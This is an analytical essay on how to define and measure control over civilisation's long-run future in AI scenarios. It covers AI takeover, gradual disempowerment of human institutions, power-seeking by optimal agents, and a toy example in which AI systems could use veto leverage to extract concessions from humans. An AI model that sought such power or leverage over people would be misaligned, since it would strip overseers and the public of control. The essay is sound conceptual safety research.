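# What it means for an agent or group to hold control over the long-run future

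## Sorting AI outcomes by who ends up in control

Some scenarios of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) end with AI systems running the world. Others end with a dictator who used AI to take power, or with a civilisation that nobody controls. To compare these scenarios, researchers can sort them by who is in control at the end.

AI outcomes can be sorted into three branches by who controls the long-run future, meaning the course of civilisation over thousands of years or more. In the AI branch, AI systems control it. In the human branch, some or all humans control it, so this branch includes both a worldwide democracy and a worldwide tyranny. In the nobody branch, no person, group or machine controls it, and events depend on competition or accident. Next year's election, or which firm leads the AI industry in ten years, matters to the sorting only if it settles something about that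 longer course.

People also want to use the branches for forecasting. Suppose someone gives the AI branch a probability of 30 per cent, the human branch 50 and the nobody branch 20. Those figures make sense only if every possible world belongs in exactly one branch. Otherwise, the forecast counts some worlds twice or leaves some out. Whether every world fits exactly one branch depends on what "control" means.

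### Some vocabulary

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" to mean one or more AI models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use. A chatbot is one example. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it might create files, take actions on the web or delegate tasks to other agents. Philosophers use "agent" more widely, for anyone or anything that acts on goals, which includes a person and perhaps a state.

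Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The same glossary leaves open whether these belong to a developer, a user, a particular community or society as a whole. A system can therefore be well aligned with a tyrant and dangerous to everyone else, so we could know that the world's AI systems are aligned without knowing who controls the world.

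The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. This definition includes both a route (seizure) and a result (disempowerment). But people could also gradually and willingly hand their institutions over to AI, without any seizure, and may end up with as little say as people who lost a war against machines. The AI branch is defined by the result alone, so it includes both cases.

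### End states and causes

Discussions of AI risk more often start from what causes a catastrophe than from who directs events afterward. They sort catastrophes into misuse, misalignment or accident, according to what brought them about and who, if anyone, wanted them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division into misuse and accident as already the prevailing approach, and objected that it tends to identify only the last step in a long causal chain.

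The two kinds of sorting can vary independently. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider only futures in which all or almost all humans die, and sort them by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was states, other institutions, individuals or AI. Sorting by control would divide the same futures differently. A future in which AI systems outlive everyone and pursue large projects of their own seems to belong in the AI branch, while one in which a pathogen kills everyone and the machines then run down belongs in the nobody branch. Since extinction can fall under different branches, it is not a fourth branch alongside the other three.

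Sorting outcomes by their end state is attractive partly because causes are often hard to separate. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) classes a disaster as misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, as misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and as an accident if those in power did not want it and it came about through error. She then imagines a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system for planning business strategy that will make the difference between a thriving firm and a struggling one. Bob suspects that if this sort of thing continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably doesn't hesitate to buy it. In the end the systems put all the resources of the universe into many nominally successful twenty-first-century businesses.

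All three labels partly fit this story. The AI systems' strange values win out, as in misalignment. But Bob and people like him chose the outcome knowingly, which sounds like misuse, and the legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. Grace concludes that outcomes depend on how several parties' choices interact, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values.

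Sorting by end state avoids the need to assign blame. In Grace's story, AI systems end up with the resources and use them for their own goals, which is a strong reason to put the story in the AI branch regardless of what Bob knew. But worlds that look alike at the end may call for quite different precautions at the start. Better training methods might prevent some of the outcomes in the AI branch but do little about cases like Bob's, where the buyer sees the danger and goes ahead anyway.

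### Three routes, three branches

Bales begins his paper with three ways humanity might lose power. A group of humans might use AI systems to seize power from everyone else. The spread of AI systems into more parts of life might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or shape it. Or AI systems might take over, which is the possibility he goes on to examine.

These routes match the branches only loosely, because Bales lists ways for people to lose power, and people can lose power without anything else gaining it. In the complex world of his second route, humans have lost control of events, but AI systems may or may not have gained it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that AI can cause enough disruption for humans to lose control without any AI gaining it. If that is right, "humans have lost control" and "AI is in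 control" are separate claims, and the nobody branch covers cases where the first is true and the second is false.

Writers easily forget futures that competition settles and that almost no one would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi remarks that many writers contrast a future that humanity chooses only with extinction or, especially of late, with takeover by out-of-control AI. Assadi offers this as an impression of the literature and names several exceptions, including Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. A forecaster whose only categories are "humans choose" and "AI takes over" has to force futures settled by competition into one of them.

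This sorting doesn't rank the branches from best to worst. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, and observes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society is a different matter from the loss of democratic control. The human branch includes worlds that such a dictator rules, and being in the AI branch doesn't rule out a world that is pleasant to live in.

### Why the word "control" carries the weight

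Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. Official documents that do define the word mostly mean an operator's control over an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as monitoring a system and intervening where needed. The three branches concern control over the course of civilisation, which control over individual systems does not guarantee. For example, a company might be able to halt every AI system it runs but have no say in where a world full of such systems is heading.

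The phrase "loss of control" is similarly ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Such a scenario could belong in the AI branch, if the systems direct events, or in the nobody branch, if they only destroy everyone's ability to direct events.

People who agree that the question is who controls the course of civilisation can still disagree about the answer for a particular world. One example is the figurehead case, in which humans hold every public office and board seat, but AI systems draft the laws, budgets and treaties. The humans approve whatever they are given because they cannot judge it.

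Two recent works argue that societies could drift towards something like the figurehead case. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), each cycle in which institutions bypass humans weakens their capacity to exercise judgment, until people lack the expertise and social standing to contest the machines' decisions. In this account, people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that, even without a coordinated grab for power by AI, the feedback that encouraged institutions to preserve human influence breaks down as AI displaces people. These are arguments about how institutions might behave, and nobody has observed this happen to a whole society. Still, the mere possibility of the figurehead case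 is a problem for sorting outcomes by who ends up in control.

A constitutional lawyer might well say that humans control that world, because they have the legal authority to decide and no draft takes effect without a human signature. By this meaning of control, the world belongs in the human branch.

The answer is different if controlling an outcome means being the source of what gets decided. By that definition, the world belongs in the AI branch, because AI systems wrote every clause of every law and the humans have never sent one back.

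Control could instead mean the ability to choose an aim for civilisation and reliably achieve it. The officeholders do not have that ability, since they cannot tell which draft serves which aim. The AI systems may not have it either. If thousands of them each work to a narrow brief, one on fisheries and another on pensions, and no common aim joins up their work, then nothing is choosing where civilisation goes, and the outcome belongs in the branch where nobody has control. The phrase about power moving to "optimization processes" could fit either this branch or the one where AI has control, because a process can shape events without having aims.

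The lawyer and the others can agree on who drafts, who signs and what happens next, and still classify the outcome in three different ways. They would then report different probabilities for "AI control" while expecting the same future.

More facts would help only once we knew which ones count. For instance, the officeholders could refuse to sign the drafts. The drafts might then lapse and humans would govern again, clumsily, or food and power supplies might fail within a week, in which case no one would dare refuse. A definition of control has to specify whether a veto matters if its holders never use it, and whether it still matters if using it would be ruinous.

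### Seven test cases

A definition of control that works for figureheads may fail in other cases. The seven cases below test different parts of the notion, and the analysis ends with a verdict on each.

- *The figurehead case.* Humans hold every office, and nothing becomes law or policy without their approval. They approve whatever AI systems draft, because they cannot judge it.

- *The loyal-agents case.* One person rules the world through AI systems that obey. The ruler gives the orders, and the systems do the governing, the policing and the fighting that no individual could do alone.

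- *The divided-holdings case.* Humans govern Earth, and AI systems govern everything beyond it. Neither side can dislodge the other. Nearly all the resources lie on one side of the line, and nearly everything that people have so far cared about lies on the other.

- *The race case.* Rival organisations compete for markets, territory and power. Humans own them and AI systems run them. Each organisation does what it must to keep up with the rest, and together they arrive at a world that none of them wanted.

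- *The founders' charter case.* A group of humans once wrote a charter for civilisation and built AI systems to enforce it for ever. Nobody can now amend it, and that includes the systems that enforce it. Assadi points to features of AI that might make such permanence possible: the systems need not age or die, and if their goals drift it may be possible to reset them to an earlier state.

- *The upload case.* The decisive actors are software copies of human minds. Each began as a copy of a particular person, but the copies have changed a great deal since then, and some of them might no longer recognise the people they came from.

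- *The steward case.* One AI system could overrule every person and every government. It gives people the future they want. If it ever stopped doing so, they would have no means of making it resume.

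## What control is, and how it differs from influence

Political scientists and philosophers debated power and control long before anyone applied the words to AI. Most of their definitions concern power over other people. Control over the long-run future is a little different, and the older definitions help show how.

### Getting people to do things

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so without him, and most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed the credit. A policeman who waves traffic off its usual course does have power over the drivers. Dahl therefore defined A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

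Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably for convenience, but granted that other purposes require us to distinguish them. Sorting futures by who controls them is one such purpose. Suppose the Senate has a 10 per cent chance of raising taxes, and a president's televised appeal increases that chance to 40 per cent. The president has power by Dahl's definition, but the Senate will still probably refuse. He has influence, meaning that he can change how likely an outcome is but can't settle it. Many people have a little influence over the long-run future, so we can't sort futures into branches by who has influence.

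Influence can also work against the person who has it. Dahl imagines asking his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming instead, though he would have stayed at home if he hadn't been asked. Dahl calls this negative power, and his measure of power does not depend on what the powerful person intends. But it would be odd to say that the father controls where his son goes, although if he noticed the pattern, he could at least keep the boy at home by saying nothing. The organisations in the race case may be in a similar position, since each of them changes the course of events a great deal but none gets the world it wanted.

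According to Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, sociologists favour Max Weber's older definition of power as the chance that people will realise their own will in a social action even if others resist. This is closer to control, because it requires both an aim and some prospect of success against opposition. But it is still about dealings between people, and Dahl explicitly limited his own definition to those. An agent might settle parts of the long-run future, such as whether anyone survives or what happens to distant galaxies, without getting any particular person to do anything.

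*Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* describes the social scientist James March's proposal that people have control over the future to the degree that their own actions can narrow the range of outcomes. But people may be able to narrow the range without being able to choose which of the remaining outcomes occurs. For example, someone who could release a pathogen that kills everyone could narrow the range of futures drastically. If they held back, they might still have no say in whether humanity survived the next danger, or in what it went on to build.

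### Having an ability and using it

"Power" can refer to what someone does or to what they are able to do. Bales contrasts power over others with "power-to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, citing the philosopher Peter Morriss among others. People keep this capacity when they aren't using it, just as someone who can speak French keeps that ability while asleep.

Control over the future is also better understood as an ability. If someone had control only while exercising it, a ruler who could overturn any decision would lose control whenever events happened to go as the ruler wished, and regain it at the first disagreement. The steward can therefore have control even if it never overrules anyone, though whether its restraint makes the world better is a matter of values.

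Abilities are harder to observe than actions. Dahl describes a corporation whose president announces policies that the top officials always obey. The head of the sales department turns out to have suggested every policy first. Dahl uses the example to show that timing is evidence of who has power over whom. But timing alone isn't conclusive, because the head of sales may suggest only what the president would have wanted anyway. We would also need to know what would happen if the two disagreed.

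*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) proposes a test of this sort for an agent's control over its own actions. I control raising my arm if I wouldn't have raised it without intending to, and if I would also have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. We can extend the test to outcomes. The man on the street corner fails because the drivers would have kept to the right whatever he intended. A lucky gambler fails because the same intention would usually have ended in a loss.

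The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a controller can drive the thing it controls into whichever of that thing's normal states the controller wants. So a motorist whose car turns only left isn't in control of it, because cars can normally turn right too. But a motorist can control a car that can't fly, because flying isn't among a car's normal states.

The normal states of a civilisation are less obvious than those of a car. A car comes with a manual and can be compared with millions of others, but we have only one civilisation and have seen only its early history. A claim about who controls the future therefore has to specify the possibilities in question. It might concern whether people survive, for instance, or who uses the resources beyond Earth.

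The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) observes in *A new control problem?* that control can be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in bad weather or when tired, while a poor one may manage only when alert on a dry road. Whoever steers a civilisation over thousands of years will face many difficult conditions, so their control would have to be robust.

### Setting goals and reaching them

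Chin and colleagues define an agent as being in control if it can set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that the agent wants, or a set of such states, any of which would satisfy it. They include setting goals because deciding what to do is as much a part of being in control as doing it. They set no universal threshold for "plausibly" or "reliably", since both depend on context. Landing a person on the moon, for example, was not a plausible goal for most of history but had become one by the middle of the twentieth century.

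They then set out four requirements for being in control.

**Setting and resetting goals.** An agent must be able to add goals and to abandon those that have failed or that it no longer wants. For example, a retailer may change its products to become more profitable, or close its shops and sell only online. In the founders' charter case, people can presumably still form wishes about how civilisation should be run, but no one can replace the goals that the enforcing systems pursue.

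Control requires **a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting**. The agent, or whatever it uses to pursue its goals, must find out what is going on, choose and carry out a response, then check what changed. Choosing well requires a good enough model of what the agent is trying to steer. The officeholders in the figurehead case can act by withholding their signatures, but they have no such model.

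**Control requires enough variety of response.** Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety relates an agent's range of responses to the range of disturbances it must counter. A heating system that can handle mild weather but not a blizzard has too little variety, as does one that measures the temperature only once a year. They apply the same idea to politics, where a democracy needs ways to correct its mistakes and may lack them if elections are too far apart.

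They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, and only the second has to match the disturbances. A boiler powerful enough to heat the building in a blizzard won't do so if its settings never let it run at full power. This distinction is compatible with treating control as an ability. A government that leaves its AI systems running because it likes the results may well be in control. But if it would leave them running even when it badly wanted to stop them, because it feared the consequences or could never agree to act, then its power to switch them off gives it no control.

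**Aligned parts.** When an agent works through others, their goals must fit its own well enough on matters that affect the work. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to deliver the right parcels on time, but their hobbies don't matter. This requirement often trades off against the previous one, because drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises but can also depart further from what the company wants.

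An agent can meet all four requirements without directing every detail. The company doesn't steer the trucks, and a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. Control also doesn't require certainty, since any loop can break down and any agent can face a disturbance too large for it to handle.

### The sunrise, the lottery and the thermostat

Humanity could adopt the goal that the sun should rise every morning, and it would succeed for the foreseeable future. But the sun rises whatever we do, so Chin and colleagues exclude this goal as a foregone conclusion. For the same reason, a group that wants what is bound to happen anyway doesn't control the future.

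Chin and colleagues also treat any goal that an agent reliably achieves through inaction as a foregone conclusion, which seems too strict. A dam keeper might watch the water level all night and leave the gates shut because the level is right. He gets what he wants by doing nothing, but he could have emptied the reservoir. Elsewhere they accept that an agent can decide to do nothing as part of a working loop, so they probably don't mean to exclude him. It would be clearer to ask whether the agent could have brought about a different result, as the keeper could but someone who wants the sun to rise could not.

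Someone who wins the lottery without cheating does not control the draw, because no one can reliably win that way. Similarly, a political movement might see its favourite future come about through a run of accidents, in which case its members would have got what they wanted without having controlled the outcome.

The thermostat is a harder case. It senses the temperature of an office, compares it with a target of 20°C, and turns the heating on or off. With a strong enough boiler, it keeps the office at the target very reliably. Chin and colleagues still attribute control to the person who set the target, because the thermostat sets no goals of its own and is the means by which that person gets a comfortable office.

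Many AI systems, even very capable ones, could be classed with the thermostat. Chin and colleagues allow that others might count as agents that set goals if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not they are conscious. There is no sharp line between the two groups. A system asked to "run the economy well" has to work out what running it well involves, and so takes over part of the goal-setting.

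### Three ways for humanity to lose power

Bales distinguishes three forms that human disempowerment could take.

Domination is being subject to someone else's illegitimate power. Power over people can be legitimate, as in Bales's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of the influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation, with AI systems playing the key role instead.

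Only disenfranchisement is directly about the long-run future. Domination and incapacitation concern how people are treated and what lives they can lead, and either could happen while humans still decided where civilisation was going. Conversely, Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. This is close to the divided-holdings case. The humans in it could have excellent lives but no say in most of what happens, and Bales leaves it somewhat open whether we should call them disempowered.

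Even disenfranchisement isn't quite the same as loss of control, because Bales defines disenfranchisement by influence, and humans might lose the ability to settle any large question long before they lost all influence. Disenfranchisement also concerns humanity as a whole. If one human dictator directs civilisation, as in the loyal-agents case, nearly everyone has lost their say, but humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

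AI systems could gain power without taking it from humans, because, as Bales points out, dominating others is different from having the power to do things. Domination always has a victim, but a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do things and may give the patients more of it too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, is about the power to do things, so it doesn't immediately follow that humans would suffer any of these losses.

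They could still lose a great deal, for example if AI systems took the resources that people need. Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. Much depends on whether AI systems have goals that cover long periods and large scales. If a trading system's goal is always to make more money, with no limit on when or how, the shape of civilisation matters to that goal. It matters very little if the system's only goal is to give advice on a single trade within the next minute. Disempowerment through power over people also requires that the systems be strong enough to coerce humans, but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless, and that force serve them better than trade.

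In 2024, Bales thought that the existing arguments for these assumptions were speculative and that the matter was unsettled. He was judging how likely radical disempowerment is, but his three categories are useful regardless of how likely it is.

### Controlling AI and controlling outcomes

Chin and colleagues give examples of people losing control without any AI gaining it, such as courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals with fake submissions. Each AI system may be doing exactly what its user asked, and the user could switch it off at any time. But if a court receives more forgeries than it can check, it can no longer reliably find out what happened. In terms of Ashby's law, the disturbances exceed the court's capacity to respond, so it has lost control of its verdicts.

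Humans might also keep control of some outcomes without being able to direct AI systems, much as a country can feed its people without commanding the foreign farmers it buys from. Chin and colleagues offer their framework partly as a way to think about this possibility. To count as control, though, success would have to be more than luck. The people in the steward case don't reliably achieve their goal, because they depend on another agent continuing to share it.

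Nyholm argues that self-control is good, and perhaps valuable for its own sake, but that wanting complete control over another person is wrong. He objects that some prominent writers on AI, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, write as if humans should always want as much control as they can get. He is mainly concerned with robots that look and behave like people, where wanting complete control might at least symbolise something bad. His distinction also applies to the long-run future, since anyone who controlled it would have a great deal of control over people not yet born. Considerable control over someone else is often harmless, as when parents control a small child, but the parents' control normally ends when the child grows up.

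### Could anyone control a civilisation?

Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society. Chin and colleagues discuss a recent version of this view by Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this account, a society continually reproduces itself according to its own logic, rather than turning inputs into outputs as a machine does. Outsiders can therefore only "perturb" a social system, not instruct it, and the system's own workings determine what happens next. Watson and Brezovec compare political systems to turbulent ecologies, prone to sudden shifts, and consider the hope of controlling them a fantasy. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that a system's own logic can sustain.

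Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control. Someone who practises it observes how a system works and shapes its conditions, without giving orders. The delivery company does much the same when it offers drivers a bonus for meeting a target. If such methods reliably lead to the results someone wants, that person is in control, however imperfectly. They add that without the word "control", we could no longer distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't.

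The reply shows that indirect control is still control, but not that anyone has ever had even indirect control over something as large as a civilisation, or could keep it for thousands of years. If Watson and Brezovec are right about systems of that size, then the definition of control is sound, but every possible future is one that nobody controls. Whether they are right is partly an empirical question. Past rulers had little information about their societies and few means of acting on it, so their failures are only weak evidence about agents with far more of both.

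### A working definition

Chin and colleagues' definition needs one change before we can use it to classify futures. In its general form, an agent is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has reliable means of achieving them. A prisoner who has given up on leaving and aims only to read a book a week could meet that standard. Chin and colleagues would answer that control comes in levels, and that the prisoner has only a low level of it. A definition can account for this by borrowing the word "whichever" from Dennett and requiring that the agent can bring about whichever of several results it chooses on a stated matter.

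An agent has control over a question, such as whether people survive or who uses the resources beyond Earth, if it can make any of several open answers its goal and reliably bring that answer about. The answers are open if the agent's actions could decide between them. An agent that makes some answers more or less likely, but can't settle the question, has influence over it.

Control in this sense is always held by a particular agent, over a particular question, for a particular period. If one person gives all the orders, it may be wrong to say that "humans" are in control. In the divided-holdings case, humans may control how people live on Earth while AI systems control what happens to other stars, so "Who is in control?" has no single answer unless we specify what is being controlled.

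The period of control is the time during which the agent can choose, which can be much shorter than the time the results last. The founders controlled what rules civilisation would live by during the months they spent drafting their charter, because they could have written a different one. A thousand years later, the rules are the same and nobody can choose others. Anyone assigning that world to a branch has to specify which of the two dates they mean.

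## Measuring degrees of influence over future outcomes

An agent either controls a question or doesn't, but influence over it comes in degrees. Game theorists, political scientists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to measure influence, and these can give different results even for a very simple world.

Suppose AI systems draft one of two plans for civilisation. Plan X is to settle other planets quickly, and plan Y is to settle them slowly. Humans approve or reject the draft. If they reject it, the status quo S continues and nobody leaves Earth.

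| | Humans approve | Humans reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems propose X | X | S |
| AI systems propose Y | Y | S |

This is roughly the figurehead case reduced to one decision, except that it leaves open whether the humans can judge what they sign.

### Ensuring and preventing

In game theory, an effectivity function lists the sets of outcomes that each group of players can guarantee, whatever everyone else does. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) traces its use back to Rosenthal in 1972 and to Moulin and Peleg in 1982. The researcher Scott Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, uses a similar idea to define what any agent with a choice of options can do:

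$$O \in \text{Ensure} \iff \exists a \; \forall e : \; a \cdot e \in O$$

$$O \in \text{Prevent} \iff \exists a \; \forall e : \; a \cdot e \notin O$$

Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent controls a set of outcomes if it can both ensure and prevent it. The agent can ensure the set if it has an option that leads to an outcome in the set however everything else turns out, and can prevent the set if it has an option that never leads to one.

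In the example, the humans can ensure that something changes by approving the draft, and prevent any change by rejecting it. They therefore control whether anything changes, which means the AI systems can't also control it. But nobody controls whether X happens. Either side can prevent X, the humans by rejecting the draft and the AI systems by proposing Y, so neither side can ensure it.

In *Beyond Ability*, Wang (2026) objects to treating everyone who can't bring about an outcome as equally powerless. A member of a board that requires unanimity can't pass a motion alone but can block it, while an ordinary voter can do neither. In Wang's reverse case, any one of several monitors can trigger an emergency shutdown, but none can guarantee that it won't happen. In our example, both sides can veto X, which gives each of them leverage. If the humans badly want X, the AI systems could demand something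 in return for drafting it.

Under these definitions, adding a remote possibility can remove an agent's control. Garrabrant describes someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella. If we add the possibility that a meteor hits Earth before this person is born, they no longer control whether they carry one, because none of their options ensures that they do. Similarly, if the AI systems could decline to submit any plan, the humans couldn't ensure change. They therefore wouldn't control whether anything changes, even if the AI systems had always submitted a plan. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests avoiding this problem by stating what an agent controls under an assumption, such as that there is no meteor. Our working definition of control needs such assumptions less often, because it requires only reliable success.

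In another way, the definitions count too much as control. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options. If rejecting a draft would cut off the food supply, rejection is still an option in the table, so by the definitions the humans still control whether anything changes.

Whether the humans can read the drafts also makes no difference. If they can, they can adopt a policy of approving X and rejecting Y, but this guarantees only that the outcome is X or S, which they could already guarantee by rejecting everything. Reading makes a difference only if we describe the outcomes in more detail and record which plan the humans turned down. Humans who can read the drafts then control whether they approve X and reject Y, rather than the reverse. Similarly, Garrabrant's umbrella carrier gains control over whether the umbrella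 matches the weather only if they can see the weather first.

### Differences in probability

Dahl measured power by subtraction. He took the probability of an outcome if A acts in a certain way, and subtracted its probability if A does not. Suppose that the AI systems propose X with probability 0.7, and that the humans approve whatever they receive with probability 0.9. Then:

$$P(X \mid \text{humans approve}) - P(X \mid \text{humans reject}) = 0.7 - 0 = 0.7$$

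$$P(X \mid \text{AI proposes } X) - P(X \mid \text{AI proposes } Y) = 0.9 - 0 = 0.9$$

The figures sum to 1.6, so they can't be shares of a whole, and they don't show that the AI systems have somewhat more than half of the influence over X. X needs both a proposal and an approval, so each side gets credit for much the same thing. Some indices of voting power avoid this double counting by dividing a fixed total among the voters.

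Each side's figure depends only on the other side's habits. If the humans began to approve everything, the AI systems' figure would rise from 0.9 to 1, but the humans' figure would stay at 0.7, because a rejection would still stop X. We therefore couldn't tell from the humans' own figure that they had begun to approve everything.

Dahl's measure and Garrabrant's definitions give the same result for whether anything changes. The humans' approval raises the chance of change from 0 to 1, while the AI systems' choice to propose X instead of Y doesn't affect it, because these humans are equally ready to approve either plan. If the humans approved X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.2, the AI systems could raise the chance of change by 0.7 by proposing X instead of Y.

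### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into later states of the world. Imagine an observer who sees only the later state and tries to work out what the agent did. If every action leads to the same place, the observer learns nothing and the agent has no empowerment. For a finite number of actions and states, the formula in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) becomes:

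$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a} p(a) \sum_{z} p(z \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(z \mid a)}{p(z)}$$

In this formula, a is an action, z is a later state, p(z | a) is the probability of z after a, and p(z) is the probability of z averaged over the agent's actions. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The "max" means we choose the mixture of actions, p(a), that would carry the most information. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that this mixture doesn't describe how the agent actually behaves.

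*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that when chance plays no part, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different states the agent's actions can lead to. If the humans always approve, the AI systems can bring about either X or Y, so they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the humans always reject, the AI systems have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the humans approve with probability 0.9, the AI systems have 0.9 bits, because one time in ten the outcome is S regardless of what they proposed.

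The humans have 1 bit whatever the AI systems propose, because rejecting a proposal always leads to S and approving one never does. As with Dahl's measure, the humans' figure would stay the same if they stopped rejecting proposals.

Someone who uses this measure must also decide which differences between outcomes count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor", which picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor detects only whether anything has changed, the humans have 1 bit and the AI systems have none. If it also distinguishes X from Y, the AI systems can have as much as the humans.

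Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. Suppose someone swaps the "approve" and "reject" stamps without telling the humans. An observer could still work out from the outcome which stamp the humans had used, so the humans would keep their 1 bit of empowerment, but they would get a plan whenever they wanted S. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a similar result for a related quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal from what happens. It also shows that an AI trying to maximise a person's empowerment might give that person great influence over trivial details rather than let them reach every goal they might have.

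### Success across many goals

Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), starts from goals. It defines the average optimal value of a state, which for a finite list of possible goals is:

$$\bar{V}(s) = \sum_{R} p(R) \, V_R(s)$$

R is a reward function, which expresses a possible goal by scoring each state, and p(R) is the probability of that goal. V_R(s) is the total reward an agent could expect from state s onward if it pursued R as well as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. To get from this to Turner's measure, written POWER, we leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent receives anyway, and multiply the rest by (1 − γ)/γ, which stops the total from growing merely because the future is long.

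For a single decision, we can give X, Y and S independent random scores between 0 and 1 and calculate the average score each side could get. If the humans always approve the AI systems' drafts, the AI systems can get whichever of X and Y scores higher, which averages 2/3. If the humans always reject the drafts, the AI systems get S, which averages 1/2. An agent with no choice still averages 1/2 because the outcome will suit many of its possible goals by luck, so the number is useful mainly for comparing situations.

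Unlike the earlier measures, this one distinguishes humans who can read the drafts from humans who can't. If the AI systems propose X with probability 0.7, humans who can read the drafts score about 0.67. Humans who know those odds but can't tell which plan is in front of them score about 0.65. Someone free to choose among all three outcomes would score 0.75.

Turner and co-authors developed the measure to study why an AI system might seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that, in one class of environments, agents that plan optimally tend to avoid a state they can never leave, because it cuts them off from every other state. But the measure is a poor guide to how much power people have, because it assumes optimal planning, and even people who can read a draft may not understand what it will lead to.

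### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, allow for people who plan badly. In their measure, the power of a human h in state s is:

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} V_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

G_h is the set of goals the person might have, and V_h(s, g) is the probability that they would reach goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes one certain success worth more than two 50% chances of success. Someone who is certain to get whichever of k outcomes they choose has log₂ k bits of power.

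We can treat the humans in the example as one person who reads each draft, with X, Y and S as the possible goals and ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment. This person gets their goal with probability 0.7 if they want X, 0.3 if they want Y, and 1 if they want S. Their power is log₂(0.7² + 0.3² + 1²), or about 0.66 bits. If the AI systems drafted whichever plan the person asked for, the person's power would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

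So far we've assumed that the person acts sensibly on each goal, but Heitzig and Potham also let people act partly from habit. Suppose that nine times in ten the person signs whatever arrives, even if they want to keep S. They would then get S only one time in ten when they wanted it, and their power would fall to log₂(0.49 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about −0.76 bits, while the other measures would stay the same. Power can be negative when someone has very little say.

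I think this makes it the best of the five for the figurehead case, but someone has to supply the facts about habit. A record of approving nine drafts in ten isn't enough, because the humans may simply like most of the plans. For the same reason, timing couldn't settle who ran Dahl's corporation.

Some of the measure's other assumptions are deliberately unrealistic. One is that people expect the worst from an AI system except where it has committed itself in advance. A person who wants X and must decide before seeing the draft therefore expects Y. Approving looks no better to them than rejecting, so they choose at random, and their power is about 0.20 bits. If the AI systems publicly committed to proposing X, their power would rise to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to give an AI system that maximises human power a reason to make such commitments.

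They want AI systems to pursue human power as an objective, so they need to add it up across people and over time. The score for a moment is:

$$U(s) = -\left( \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)} \right)^{\eta}$$

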